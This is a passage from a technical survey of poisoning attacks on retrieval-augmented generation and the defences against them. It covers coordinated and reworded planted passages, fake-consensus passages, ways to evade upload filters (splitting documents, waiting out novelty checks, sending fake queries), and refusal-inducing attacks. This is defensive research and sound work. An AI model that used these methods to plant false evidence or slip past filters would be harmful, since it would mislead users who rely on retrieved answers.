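Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also compare vectors, but try to isolate the answer each passage supports. A separate open model, the encoder, processes the question alone and then with each passage, and the change in its internal state shows that passage's effect. The software subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A minority of extreme values can't move this point far. The software then keeps up to half of the passages, choosing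 those closest to the median and to their nearest neighbours.

For the question "what group sang stairway to heaven?", two planted passages among ten were clearly separated from the others. Quan and colleagues report consistently low attack success rates across three question sets, three families of generator and three attacks. They also prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted passage if honest passages are in the majority, lie close together and are clearly separated from the planted ones. They acknowledge that not every false passage will be separated in this way. A true passage that disagrees with the majority could also be separated from the rest, and RAGSentinel would then remove it.

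Vector-based methods may have particular trouble detecting small factual changes. Mohanty and colleagues describe earlier research in which changing one number in a document barely changed its vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 out of 1. PRA-RAG could therefore fail to distinguish two passages that differ only in giving 1931 or 1937. RAGSentinel may do better because its encoder processes each passage together with the question.

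### Agreement in long answers

A long answer contains many facts, and the passages may agree on some and disagree on others. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, therefore compare individual sentences. Their system treats the sentences in 20 retrieved passages as claims and uses an entailment model to find support and contradiction between claims from different passages. It also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims. Each claim $c$ then gets a score:

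$$s(c) = \log(1 + n(c)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{trust}(c) + \beta\,\tilde{r}(c)$$

Here $n(c)$ is the number of claims that support $c$, $\mathrm{trust}(c)$ is a rough rating of the website, $\tilde{r}(c)$ is the retrieval score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Because of the logarithm, the first supporting claim raises the score much more than the tenth.

MIRAGE removes claims until it has a well-supported set with few contradictions. If the remaining claims still contradict one another too often, or come from too few websites, it discards all the passages and the model answers from memory. Otherwise, the model writes its answer from the remaining claims.

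A test of MIRAGE used four sets of long-answer questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing passages that contained subtle errors. When half of the passages contained errors, GPT-4o-mini's average score for factual accuracy was 53.9 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and 83.4 with MIRAGE. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 41.7 to 71.9.

When every passage contained errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.9 with ordinary RAG, 78.0 with MIRAGE and 75.9 with no retrieval. Most of MIRAGE's improvement over ordinary RAG came from ignoring the passages, which helps only if the model can answer correctly without them, and in a data void it probably can't.

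Eletter and colleagues assume that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. Their test fits this assumption well because GPT-4o-mini altered the passages one by one, so the errors did not have to match. Planted passages that all gave the same false answer, such as 1937, would support one another. The results are therefore good evidence that MIRAGE handles scattered mistakes, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a coordinated attack.

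### Results across 13 attacks

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences, mostly with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. Of the defences, only RobustRAG combines separate answers. TrustRAG groups similar passages and also consults the model's own knowledge. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG rely more on the model to sort good passages from bad.

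Seven of the attacks aim for a particular wrong answer. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 1–33% |
| InstructRAG | 36–62% | 37–57% |
| AstuteRAG | 33–69% | 23–48% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 39–46% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 68–72% |

The other three defences, which rephrase the question or filter suspicious text, did little against these attacks. TrustRAG did best by far, but Tan and colleagues point out that defences like it work less well when the model doesn't know enough about the subject to recognise a false passage.

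RobustRAG did worse in this benchmark than in its own researchers' tests, probably mainly because planted texts made up most of the five retrieved passages. Its guarantee requires a majority of clean passages. Its keyword threshold is also weak with so few passages. The default threshold is a fifth of the answers, so with five answers, a keyword that appears in only one is kept. It isn't clear whether the benchmark used the default.

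The remaining six attacks try to make the system refuse to answer. They succeeded up to 53% of the time against RobustRAG, but at most 15% of the time against InstructRAG and AstuteRAG. One of these attacks never succeeded without a defence but succeeded 14% of the time with RobustRAG. This is probably because RobustRAG sometimes declined to answer for reasons unrelated to the attack, and the benchmark counted those refusals as successful attacks.

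Attacks succeeded much less often when the corpus contained more passages with the correct answer. Without an attack, the top five passages retrieved from the original Natural Questions corpus usually included only one with the correct answer. If an attack replaced that passage, no method of counting votes could recover the answer. Zhang and colleagues added more passages with correct answers to the corpus in two stages. With no defence, the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. The success rate of the most resilient attack fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

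Retrieving up to 30 passages from the original corpus didn't help much, because most of the extra passages were irrelevant. An operator who wants a larger margin therefore needs more passages that answer the question, and a longer list of results may not provide them.

### Lost accuracy, extra computation and minority facts

Reading each passage separately can lower accuracy even when nobody has planted a malicious passage. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, it scored 78 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 71 with RobustRAG's decoding method and 65 with its keyword method. A model that reads each passage alone also can't connect facts from two passages, as some questions require. For example, one passage might name a bridge's designer and another might give the designer's birthplace.

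Reading passages in small groups helps with both problems. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, the decoding method was 7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary RAG, but reading the passages in groups of three removed the difference. But ten passages make only four groups, and one planted passage can spoil its group, so the certified minimum falls.

With ten passages, the keyword method runs the model eleven times, once for each passage and once to write the answer. The passage runs are short and can happen in parallel, so RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Tan and colleagues measured about 26 seconds per answer for RobustRAG and 6 seconds for PRA-RAG on their own setup. RAGSentinel runs its encoder eleven times for ten passages but runs the generator only once. TriShieldRAG's panel uses three model calls,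 or six if the models disagree.

Harmless disagreement can also cause mistakes. When TriShieldRAG's models disagree, the system drops the least trusted passages and tries again. When no passages had been planted, this step discarded a legitimate passage on 11 of 100 questions because the models had worded the same fact differently.

Majority methods are also likely to reject a true fact that only one source contains. Suppose a historian finds the original opening notice for the bridge and corrects the date on the council's website, while nine older pages still repeat a misprint. The corrected page loses the vote by nine to one, a margin that looks very secure. MIRAGE gives some weight to trusted websites, but Eletter and colleagues designed it so that no single trusted source can override broad disagreement. This protects against one compromised site but also prevents a correction on a single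 site from winning the vote.

Recently changed facts are especially vulnerable, because the new fact first appears on one page while many pages still give the old one. An operator can reduce the harm by showing the minority answer and its source instead of deleting them. A reader who sees "1937, from nine pages; 1931, from the council archive" can at least open the archive page and check.

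## Whether agreeing passages are independent

If nine pages repeat the same misprinted date, they provide only one piece of evidence. A fairer vote would count the distinct sources of the date rather than the pages.

An evidence root is the original observation or document from which later reports derive. Reports corroborate one another when they agree and come from different roots. Suppose the council archive and the newspaper both say the Tarn Street Bridge opened in 1931. The reports have two roots if a clerk recorded the opening and a reporter attended it, but only one if the reporter copied the date from a council notice. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses this test in a grading prompt. An AI judge groups an answer's cited sources by root, ignoring how many websites they come from, and passes the answer only if it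 finds at least two roots. The judge works from the documents' text, so it may miss copying that the text doesn't reveal.

### Copied news and how models count it

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies by comparing overlapping five-word sequences. They found that 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matches they labelled were news agency stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out the matching article for many copies.

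The researchers then tested whether models treat copies as confirmations. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no relevant knowledge, and presented each claim in one or more reports from invented outlets. The models had to say whether each claim was true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
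|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

*Share of false claims that each model accepted.*

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overreacted. Counting the three copies as one report should have led it to accept about 64% of the claims, but it accepted none. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. All four models tested are now old.

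A note about a passage's origin can also be false. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Such notes should therefore come from the operator's own records, not from the retrieved pages.

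### When an added report is redundant

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a formal test for whether another report adds evidence. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown truth, $R$ the reports a system already has, and $Z$ a new report. The new report is redundant if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ would reduce uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already knew $R$. It doesn't depend on wording. A page that retells an old report in entirely new words can add no information, and two identical sentences can both be informative if their writers checked the fact separately.

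Bara proves that no method that sees only the reports can always tell these cases apart. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, each report is right 70% of the time, and two reports both answer yes. If the second report is a copy, the probability that the answer is yes remains 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 84.5\%$$

A method that sees only the reports receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same probability. That probability can't be both 70% and 84.5%. The best compromise is the midpoint, which is off by about 7.2 percentage points in either case. For reports that are right with probability $p$, the unavoidable error is

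$$\delta(p) = \frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[p^2 + (1-p)^2]}$$

Choosing the output at random doesn't help on average. The proof holds even when the method is given the reliability of each report, which an operator usually doesn't know.

However many reports derive from one original source, together they can't contain more information about the truth than that source does. For example, nine pages that copy a misprint provide no more evidence than the original misprint. But a second report from the same source can still be useful, because it may include details that the first left out.

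### A discount for shared roots

Between full independence and exact copying, an operator can give each report a reduced weight. For $m$ reports from one root, the discount is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + \rho(m - 1)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reports' errors. The reports together count as $m\kappa$ independent ones. If six passages share a root and the operator assumes a $\rho$ of 0.9, $\kappa$ is 1/5.5, or about 0.18, and the six count as about 1.1.

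| Reports from one root | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.33 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.26 | 1.09 |
| 32 | 32 | 2.85 | 1.11 |

*Number of independent reports to which the group is equivalent.*

The total can never exceed $1/\rho$, so at 0.9 even a million reports count as no more than 1.11.

Bara shows that the discount is exact in a simple model. The root $E$ equals the truth plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Each report equals $E$ plus its own reading error with variance $\nu^2$. All the errors are independent and follow the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Averaging $m$ reports shrinks the reading errors but leaves the root's error untouched, so the average has variance $\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m$. Dividing the variance of a single report by this gives the number of independent reports that the group is worth:

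$$\frac{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

For other kinds of report, the formula is only an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact weights for yes-or-no reports that are right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.27 at 0.6. The Gaussian formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it somewhat overstates their weight. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes the discount for groups of sources with a shared origin and describes it as an interpolation between two exact endpoints. It has not yet estimated $\rho$ or tested the grouping rule.

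The simpler policy of counting each source once works for exact copies but discards evidence when reports are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, told them how the reports had come about, and asked them to count only the earliest report from each source. When the three reports from a source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but it made the model more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

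In the five-passage bridge example, a $\rho$ of 0.9 would reduce the three planted passages to 1.07 votes for 1937. The archive and the newspaper would count as two votes for 1931 if they had separate roots, so 1931 would win. If the newspaper had copied the council with the same $\rho$, the two would count as 1.05 votes and the result would be almost tied. The discount can therefore correct the result only if the operator already knows which passages share a root.

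### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested what happens when estimates with a shared origin are treated as independent, using one small Haiku-class language model and short memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave figures from which the model could work out a company's quarterly revenue, but the memo's total differed slightly from the true value. The model read the same memo up to 32 times, and software combined its estimates into a 95% interval for the true revenue.

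Coverage is the share of companies for which the interval contains the true value, and it should be about 0.95. When the software treated the reports as independent, coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32, because each extra report narrowed the interval without making the estimate much more accurate. The fall came from the reports' shared source. With 16 reports, coverage was 0.400 if they all came from one memo and 0.927 if each came from a different memo.

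Software that used the discount did much better, with coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. It still fell short because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. The correlation between these reading errors was about 0.72. Accounting for this correlation raises $\rho$ from 0.33 to about 0.81, so 32 reports count as about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.9. This correction brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. The same problem could affect an operator who asks one model to summarise a page several times.

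### Planted passages that form a majority

Dependence matters most when someone creates it deliberately. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027), an attacker added three passages per question, worded differently but all supporting the same wrong answer. Each of four retrieval runs used 1,000 Natural Questions items, and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the top five passages. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three did in 52.9%, which made them a majority of the model's context even though they were a negligible share of the corpus.

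When at least one planted passage reached the top five, the attack success rate was 0.576 with no defence and 0.512 with RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG, two of the aggregation methods described earlier. Both methods also reduced clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. Their results were identical because, in this short-answer version, each picks the most common of the separate answers. Their attack success rate was 0.228 when one planted passage reached the top five, 0.519 with two and 0.591 with three. Two planted passages can determine the final answer because the other three often don't agree on any answer. These results don't contradict the methods' guarantees, which require enough consistent, genuine passages.

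The researchers' own defence, CoordGuard, looks for coordination instead of trusting agreement:

1. It converts the question and passages into vectors. It scores each pair of passages by multiplying their similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question.
2. It links pairs whose scores are unusually high for that question, and treats linked passages as a group.
3. It ranks the groups by similarity, relevance and size, and removes the top one before the generator reads the passages.

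In its "always-filter" mode, CoordGuard removes every group it finds. In its gated mode, it removes a group only if the group's score exceeds a threshold set on ordinary questions.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.576 |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 21.6% | 0.512 |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 29.9% | 0.313 |
| CoordGuard, always-filter | 19.2% | 0.167 |
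| CoordGuard, gated | 31.5% | 0.331 |
| No retrieval at all | 15.5% | 0.138 |

*Results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. The two CoordGuard rows use different embedding models.*

The last row makes the always-filter result less impressive. Without any passages, the model gave the attacker's answer 13.8% of the time, probably because the same model had generated the wrong answers. The always-filter mode got close to that rate, but kept only about a fifth of the accuracy that retrieval added. It removed passages for about 90% of ordinary questions, almost as often as for attacked ones. The gated mode lost little accuracy, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

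Most of the lost accuracy came from questions whose evidence was in one source. Several legitimate passages from that source look like a coordinated group, so CoordGuard removes them. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually need evidence from several articles, the always-filter mode reduced the attack success rate from 0.735 to 0.309 and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Removing the false evidence often didn't produce the right answer. Among questions where the attack succeeded without a defence, the always-filter mode led to the correct answer 21.0% of the time and to a different wrong answer 60.8% of the time. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the correct share to 40.2%, but the experiment's design guaranteed that those lower ranks contained no planted text.

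The main test made retrieval fairly easy for the attacker by inserting the planted passages directly into a shortlist of 50. When the passages had to compete in the full corpus, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, but they made up a majority of the top five in only 19.9%. The attack succeeded 51.3% of the time with no defence, 41.7% with the two voting methods and 17.8% with CoordGuard's always-filter mode. Choosing passages to lower CoordGuard's score raised its failure rate only slightly, from 18.0% to 21.9%. In another test, less coordinated passages succeeded 29.0% of the time. None of the generators had more than 9 billion parameters.

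### Varied wording and duplicate filters

A duplicate filter can remove copies before the generator counts them, but only if it detects them. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared two kinds of Sybil passages: six planted passages with nearly identical text, and six "polymorphic" passages that supported the same false answer in different words.

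The word-overlap filter divides the number of distinct words two passages share by the number of distinct words that appear in at least one of them. The other filter compares the passages' vectors.

| Filter threshold | Copied groups caught | Varied groups caught | False alarms on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Vector similarity of 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
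| Vector similarity of 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Vector similarity of 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

*The false-alarm column covers pairs of honest passages on the same topic.*

The middle vector threshold looks good, but ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs, so the share of ordinary questions with at least one false alarm could be far higher than 1.8%. A filter based on GPT-2's fluency score caught 99.0% of the varied groups, but Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for it. The filter flagged text that scored as fluent, so it would probably flag a lot of legitimate text too.

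Lee and Kim also tested how wording affects the generator. They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions: six planted, two supporting the correct answer and two fillers. They sorted each output into one of four categories:

- **Gold:** the correct answer.
- **Hijack:** the attacker's answer.
- **Abstention:** the model declines to answer.
- **Drift:** any other answer.

| Planted passages | Gold | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
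|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Hijacks were more than five times as common with varied wording as with copies, but the model was also correct slightly more often with varied wording. The copies reduced accuracy about as much, mostly by causing refusals and other wrong answers. An operator who measured only the attack success rate would have thought the copies nearly harmless.

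Models with similar hijack rates can also differ in how often they abstain or drift. In the full benchmark, with six planted passages among the ten, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B both had hijack rates of about 21%. Qwen abstained on 36.0% of questions and drifted on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5% and drifted on 41.0%. Part of GPT-OSS's drift came from answers it didn't finish within the length limit.

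Lee and Kim emphasise that abstention and drift made up 47% to 66% of outputs when the planted passages had to compete for a place in the top ten. But these categories were about as large without an attack. For Qwen2.5-72B with one retriever, they made up 52% of outputs normally and 47% under attack. Drift also includes some correct answers, because the scoring requires an exact match. Comparing the results with and without an attack is therefore more useful than looking at the totals.

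### One passage that asserts a consensus

A forger can also claim agreement inside a single passage. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested planted passages claiming that new evidence had overturned the accepted answer and that several institutions now endorsed the attacker's. The attacker could add one passage per question and had no access to the retriever or generator. On 100 questions from each of three question sets, attack success rates were between 0.61 and 0.91 for four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Varying the number of institutions named in the passage from 5 to 25 made little difference.

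The planted passages had little competition. For Natural Questions, the researchers searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the corpus was planted. The success rates could be considerably lower with a full corpus and a larger model. The experiments included no defences.

Reading each passage separately should help, because a passage that names 15 institutions still gets only one vote. Coordination detectors are less suited to this attack because they look for groups of passages. In Li and colleagues' tests, CoordGuard was weakest against a single planted passage. Its always-filter mode still reduced the attack success rate from 0.484 to 0.213, perhaps because it grouped the planted passage with honest ones on the same subject. A more direct check is to look for the institutions' own statements and count only those that exist.

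### Screening documents at upload

An operator might prefer to stop planted passages before they enter the corpus. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) studies filters that compare each new document with a set of sample questions and reject it if it would rank highly for too many of them. An attacker can evade such filters by uploading several documents that are each relevant to only one question.

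In a corpus of 100,000 documents, ten such uploads filled the top ten results for their target question, leaving the generator no legitimate passage to compare with the attacker's claim. The claim then appeared in Qwen2.5-7B's answers for 88% of targets, compared with 0% without the attack.

Pathak and Sharma prove a limit for any filter that sees only the vectors of the uploaded documents and the sample questions. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the distribution of attack batches and $\mathcal{B}$ the distribution of honest ones, then

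$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B})$$

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. When the distributions are identical, the distance is zero, and a filter that flags 1% of honest batches can catch only 1% of attacks.

The limit is more restrictive when honest uploads closely resemble attacks. The researchers trained a classifier on every feature they thought such a filter could use. It perfectly separated attacks from ordinary single-topic batches, including those on niche topics, but did no better than chance at separating them from batches the researchers had constructed to occupy the same sparsely covered areas. On a mixture that included these constructed batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure therefore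 applies to a corpus that receives many such uploads, and a filter might do much better elsewhere.

Retrieval records collected after upload can help detect an attack. A new batch of documents on a real topic should appear in results for many users' questions, while an attack batch may appear for only one. A detector that combined this signal with the documents' age caught all the attacks at the same 1% false-alarm rate, but the test included only attackers who weren't trying to avoid it. Pathak and Sharma note that an attacker could target a popular question, wait until the documents are no longer new, or send fake queries to imitate public interest. The detector could also fail to protect the first few victims, since it needs retrieval records.

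### Why partial detection is still possible

Bara's proof shows that no method that uses only the reports can be right in every case. It doesn't rule out a method that is right most of the time, because copied reports in a particular corpus may tend to look different from independent ones.

Names are one useful clue. A rewritten article usually keeps the original's people, places and figures, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to add new ones. Metales and colleagues therefore measured the novelty of a later report $r$ relative to an earlier one $o$ as

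$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

where $E$ is the set of names, dates, figures and quotations in a report. They flagged a report as a copy if less than 40% of its items were new. Their test caught 91% of articles rewritten by Phi-4, whereas matching five-word sequences caught none. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When Phi-4 also invented extra details, the catch rate fell to 74%. Among 63 pairs of real news reports with a shared source, the test flagged only 17%, because journalists usually add material of their own.

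Bara's two-report example shows how much such a test can help. Suppose that half of the second reports in a corpus are copies, and that the test's result depends only on whether the report is a copy. With no test, the best estimate after two reports agree is about 75%. That is the right figure on average, although it is too high for every copy and too low for every independent report. These are the best estimates with the test:

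| Type of copy in the corpus | Test flags the second report | Test doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites, 91% caught | 70% | 83% |
| Journalists' rewrites, 17% caught | 70% | 76% |

The estimates for model rewrites are close to the true values of 70% for copies and 84.5% for independent reports. The test misses most copies rewritten by journalists, so the operator learns almost nothing when it doesn't flag one of their reports.

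The calculation relies on past catch rates, which a forger can change. If the operator expects the test to catch 91% of copies and a forger finds a way to avoid it entirely, the system will give 83% instead of the correct 70%. Bara demonstrated a similar failure by changing only the explanations attached to a set of reports. A vector-based filter then found 1.4 more groups on average among four reports, although the evidence was the same. Changing the true number of roots from one to four had almost no effect on the filter. Bara's test was deliberately artificial, with explanations that came from fixed templates and contained no information about the roots, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

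Imperfect copy detection can still prevent many errors. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, grouped likely copies, and showed each model only one report from each group. Without this step, Phi-4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With it, Phi-4 accepted 9% of those spread by copying, 14% of those spread by rewriting, and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by similar amounts, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

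In a simulation where outlets agreed on a false claim but wrote their reports separately, Phi-4 accepted 60% of the false claims whether or not copies were grouped. An operator needs records from outside the text, such as authenticated publication histories, to discover that such reports have a common origin. Even complete records of copying might not reveal a private agreement between two publishers. A forger can also invent two eyewitness accounts of a 1937 opening and publish them under different names, and tracing each page to its first publication would then lead to two roots.

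## Consistency with a knowledge graph

When a forger may have written all the pages that agree, an operator needs a record from another source. One option is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Tarn Street Bridge, opening date, 1931). Wikidata is a public, volunteer-edited example with more than 100 million items.

"Graph consistency" can mean three checks. A lookup searches for the answer's facts in a graph that people maintain. An ontology check tests whether a fact follows the graph's rules, such as which kinds of thing can have an opening date. A corpus-agreement check compares the answer with a graph that software built from the system's own documents, as MIRAGE does with its graph of claims. Only the first two bring in evidence from outside the corpus. A graph built from a corpus with false pages may contain the same false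 facts.

### Looking up a triple

A lookup has four steps:

1. A language model turns each claim in the answer into a triple.
2. Software links the names in the triple to entries in the graph. This step is called entity linking.
3. Software retrieves every object that the graph stores for that subject and relation.
4. Software compares those objects with the one in the answer.

If $O(s, r)$ is the set of objects stored for subject $s$ and relation $r$, the result for an answer's object $o$ is

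$$v(s, r, o) = \begin{cases} \text{confirmed} & \text{if } o \in O(s, r) \\ \text{contradicted} & \text{if } o \notin O(s, r),\ O(s, r) \neq \varnothing \text{ and } r \text{ allows one value} \\ \text{absent} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a system answers that the Tarn Street Bridge crosses the River Tarn, opened in 1937 and was the work of Mary Holt. With an invented graph entry, the lookup gives these results:

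| Triple from the answer | Value in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (Tarn Street Bridge, crosses, River Tarn) | River Tarn | Confirmed |
| (Tarn Street Bridge, opening date, 1937) | 12 May 1931 | Contradicted |
| (Tarn Street Bridge, designer, Mary Holt) | James Orr | Absent |

A bridge opens once, so the stored date rules out 1937. The software should compare dates only to the precision of the less precise one, or it would also reject a correct answer of "1931". A bridge can have two designers, so the entry for Orr doesn't rule out Holt. Other relations, such as a bridge's owner, have one value at a time but several over the years, so the software has to compare the values that applied on the date in question.

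Someone must also decide which relations allow only one value. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) infers this from the data, treating a relation as single-valued if at least 99% of its subjects have just one value. There will still be exceptions, such as the museums with several founding dates mentioned in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses Wikidata to write test questions. It kept the date with the most references and dropped the question if that didn't single out one date. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), an AI judge must answer "cannot be determined" if the evidence both supports and contradicts a triple. That rule is safer here, because if the bridge's entry listed both 1931 and 1937, the formula above would confirm either one.

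### Accuracy and coverage of lookups

In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) used Wikidata to check 76 facts from GPT-4.1 about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The software confirmed 36 (47%), found no record of 13, seemed to contradict 26 and couldn't process one. The researchers inspected the 26 apparent contradictions and found that 24 were correct facts that the software had linked to the wrong entry. For example, its search for "Hamlet" returned a 1948 film, so the lookup failed to confirm that Shakespeare wrote the play.

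The researchers report a "corrected accuracy" of 96.8%, but this measures GPT-4.1's accuracy, not the lookup's. It counts the 24 linking failures as correct and leaves out the facts that Wikidata lacked. An operator who ran the same software without inspecting the results would have gotten false contradictions for about a third of the facts, on some of the best-documented subjects.

Results also varied by type of fact. The lookup confirmed 20 of 21 birth and death years and 9 of 18 claims about authorship. It confirmed none of the 9 claims about who influenced whom, because Wikidata records few influences. These figures are approximate, since the breakdown by relation adds up to 39 confirmed facts instead of 36, but they suggest that an operator should measure coverage separately for each relation.

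Specialist graphs can help in specialist fields. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe FAITH, which checks medical answers against a graph of 3.4 million concepts. FAITH finds the shortest path between the two entities in a claim and scores how closely the relations along that path resemble the claimed one, so it doesn't need an exact match. The relations matter because "indication" and "contraindication" both link a drug to a disease. If FAITH can't find both entities, it marks the claim as unverifiable and doesn't score it.

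Clinicians marked the most serious error in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified these errors with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. The true precision is probably a little higher, because an answer could contain other errors that the clinicians hadn't marked. In 83.6% of cases, the marked error was among the five claims that FAITH scored lowest, so a reviewer could at least use the scores to decide where to look first. The answers came from models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

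Some systems use the graph to answer the question directly. Software built by Jwa and colleagues predicted which chain of relations a question was about, then followed that chain in Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. It accepted an answer only if the chain passed a check and led to exactly one result. On held-out questions, the accepted answers were right 89.8% of the time on one question set and 95.9% on a harder one, but the method accepted answers to only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions, respectively. An operator could compare these answers with the generator's, but most questions would have no accepted graph answer.

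### What an ontology catches

An ontology is a set of rules about the kinds of things in a graph and how they can relate to one another. It might allow only people to have birth dates, or limit each bridge to one opening date. Because the rules are general, software can apply them to a fact that the graph doesn't contain.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested such checks on agents that answer questions by writing database queries. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered 210 questions about UniProt, a graph of protein data, three times each. The checks examined the agents' queries and the records behind the results, not just the wording of the answers.

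The researchers illustrate the possible outcomes with questions about Dublin. If an agent queries the graph for Dublin's birth date, the check flags the query because Dublin is a city. If the agent queries it for Dublin's population, the query is right, but the check flags it if the ontology's publishers left out "population". If the user wants to know who founded Dublin and the agent searches for people born there, the query is wrong but passes because all the types fit.

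The study compared ontologies from three sources. UniProt's publishers wrote the curated one. Software derived another from patterns that occur at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rest from a summary of the data, sometimes with the names masked so that it couldn't recall the published version.

| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Artificial errors caught |
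|---|---|---|---|
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% |
| Model-written, names visible | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 54.5–69.6% |
| Model-written, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55.2–56.4% |

*The first two columns of figures cover the agents' real answers. The last covers errors that the researchers introduced into correct queries.*

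The curated ontology flagged correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, and its flags were barely more precise than random flags. Such a check is especially unhelpful with an accurate model. Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, and the curated ontology flagged 7.1% of its wrong answers and 17.4% of its correct ones. At those rates, 1,000 answers would produce about 3 useful flags and 166 false alarms. The 7.1% figure is uncertain because Sonnet gave fewer than 30 wrong answers.

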